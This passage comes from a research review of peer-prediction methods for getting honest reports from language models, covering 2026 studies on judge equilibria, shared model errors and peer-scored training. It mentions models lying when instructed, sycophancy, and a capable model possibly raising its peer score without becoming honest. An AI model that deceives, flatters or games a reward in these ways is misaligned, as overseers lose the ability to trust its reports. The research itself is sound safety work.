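Kong's guarantee of honesty also applies to the judges under the same conditions. Chen and colleagues prove that the judges converge to an honest equilibrium if they start close to honesty and their rewards have a convenient shape nearby. The proof doesn't show that judges who start out deceptive would become honest.

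The experiments compared the method with four ways of ranking answers, one of which rewards a judge for agreeing with the model that wrote the answer. The table shows the accuracy of the majority vote on four sets of exam-style questions.

| Questions | Best of the four other methods | Peer Elicitation Games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Easy | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 70.7% |
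| GPQA | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The gains on ARC-Challenge and MMLU are large. On GPQA, which has four options per question, every method did worse than random guessing would.

It is less clear that the determinant score caused the gains. On MMLU, the two DeepSeek judges improved from 42% and 46% to about 69%, while Qwen rose from 63% to 68%. The weaker judges may only have learned to copy the stronger one. None of the comparison methods rewarded the three judges for agreeing, so the experiment doesn't show whether that simpler reward would have worked as well.

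Chen and colleagues also assume that the judges' errors are independent once the true answer is known, which is doubtful for models with similar training.

### Larger tests, and the problem of shared mistakes

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, studied this problem with five models of 4 to 235 billion parameters. They collected 25 answers per question from each model, along with confidence ratings and forecasts of how the vote would split. They tried five ways of choosing an answer, including majority voting and the surprisingly popular rule, but none was consistently more accurate than taking a single answer.

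The main reason was that the models made the same mistakes. When several models got a maths question from one benchmark wrong, they converged on the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Some pairs of models tended to agree even when asked to choose between A, B, C and D after reading a string of random characters, a task with no right answer.

The surprisingly popular rule did especially badly on a small set of expert-level questions, where choosing the opposite of its answer was right 80% of the time. The rule works only if a minority knows the truth and expects the majority to be wrong, which was rarely the case among these models.

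Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also found that, when uncertain, models were better at predicting what other models would say than at identifying the truth. This is encouraging for one requirement of peer scoring, that agents have reasonably accurate beliefs about one another. It also shows why honest reports can be of little use. If a hundred models sincerely share a misconception, they can all earn good peer scores, and the designer will learn only what they believe. The study tests whether honest reports reveal the truth. It didn't reward the models for their answers or forecasts, so it doesn't test whether a reward can make reports honest.

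Agreement between models can still be useful on reasoning problems. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) took twelve candidate solutions from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and used agreement among different models to choose between them. This beat every other practical method on all the benchmarks that had room for improvement. On AIME 2024, a maths competition, it did as well as a selector that knew the correct answers. The paper attributes this success to the models making different errors, which is consistent with the failures Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found when models shared errors.

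A later training experiment looks encouraging but is hard to interpret. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters answer maths questions in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. They treated the last answer as the group's answer and scored each earlier answer by how much it helped its own model predict the last one. After training, average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points depending on the benchmark, with similar gains in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

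However, the method as described trains each model to repeat its own answers and gives the most weight to those with the lowest peer scores, so it doesn't use the peer score as a reward in the usual sense. The training formula makes answers that disagree with the group more likely, although Feng and colleagues regard this as correcting them. The gains may come from seeing other models' work during training, and they aren't evidence that rewarding high peer scores helps.

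Peer scores may also help judge sources of information. In *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, Jiang (2026) breaks a draft summary into claims, checks each source's stance on them, and uses a peer score to filter out unreliable sources before rewriting the summary. This made the summaries more accurate and harder to manipulate.

### Honest answers are only part of what the theory covers

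The theory of Bergemann and colleagues also covers what agents want, what they can do and how they act. None of these experiments asked a model to report its preferences or abilities, or tested whether it would obey an instruction that conflicted with its preferences. None of them used the peer reward itself, which relies on a table of beliefs and subtracts the agent's private payoff.

The sycophancy experiment comes closest to testing preferences. A model trained to please users behaves as if it values agreement, and the peer reward overcame that tendency in at least one model. But the training changed the tendency itself. The theory predicts that a model will honestly report a preference it still has, and the experiment did not show this.

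The deception experiments of Qiu and colleagues leave a similar gap, because they don't show what score scale Λ a designer should use. Most of the deceptive models lied because they were instructed to, not because they would gain from it. The scores could identify many of these lies, but nobody measured how much a model stood to gain from lying or how large the score had to be to outweigh that gain.

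The models trained in these experiments were also small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, whereas Qiu and colleagues scored answers from models with up to 405 billion. The studies don't show whether a much more capable model would find ways to raise its peer score without becoming more honest.

A direct test could start by training some copies of a model, but not others, to have a particular preference, such as merging code even when it is faulty. The researchers would group the copies so that one copy having the preference was evidence that its peers had it too. They could then reward the copies for reporting their preferences, without using the known answers to set the rewards, and check the reports against those answers. They could also vary how much the copies gained from being allowed to merge, to see whether they stopped reporting honestly near the point the theory predicts.
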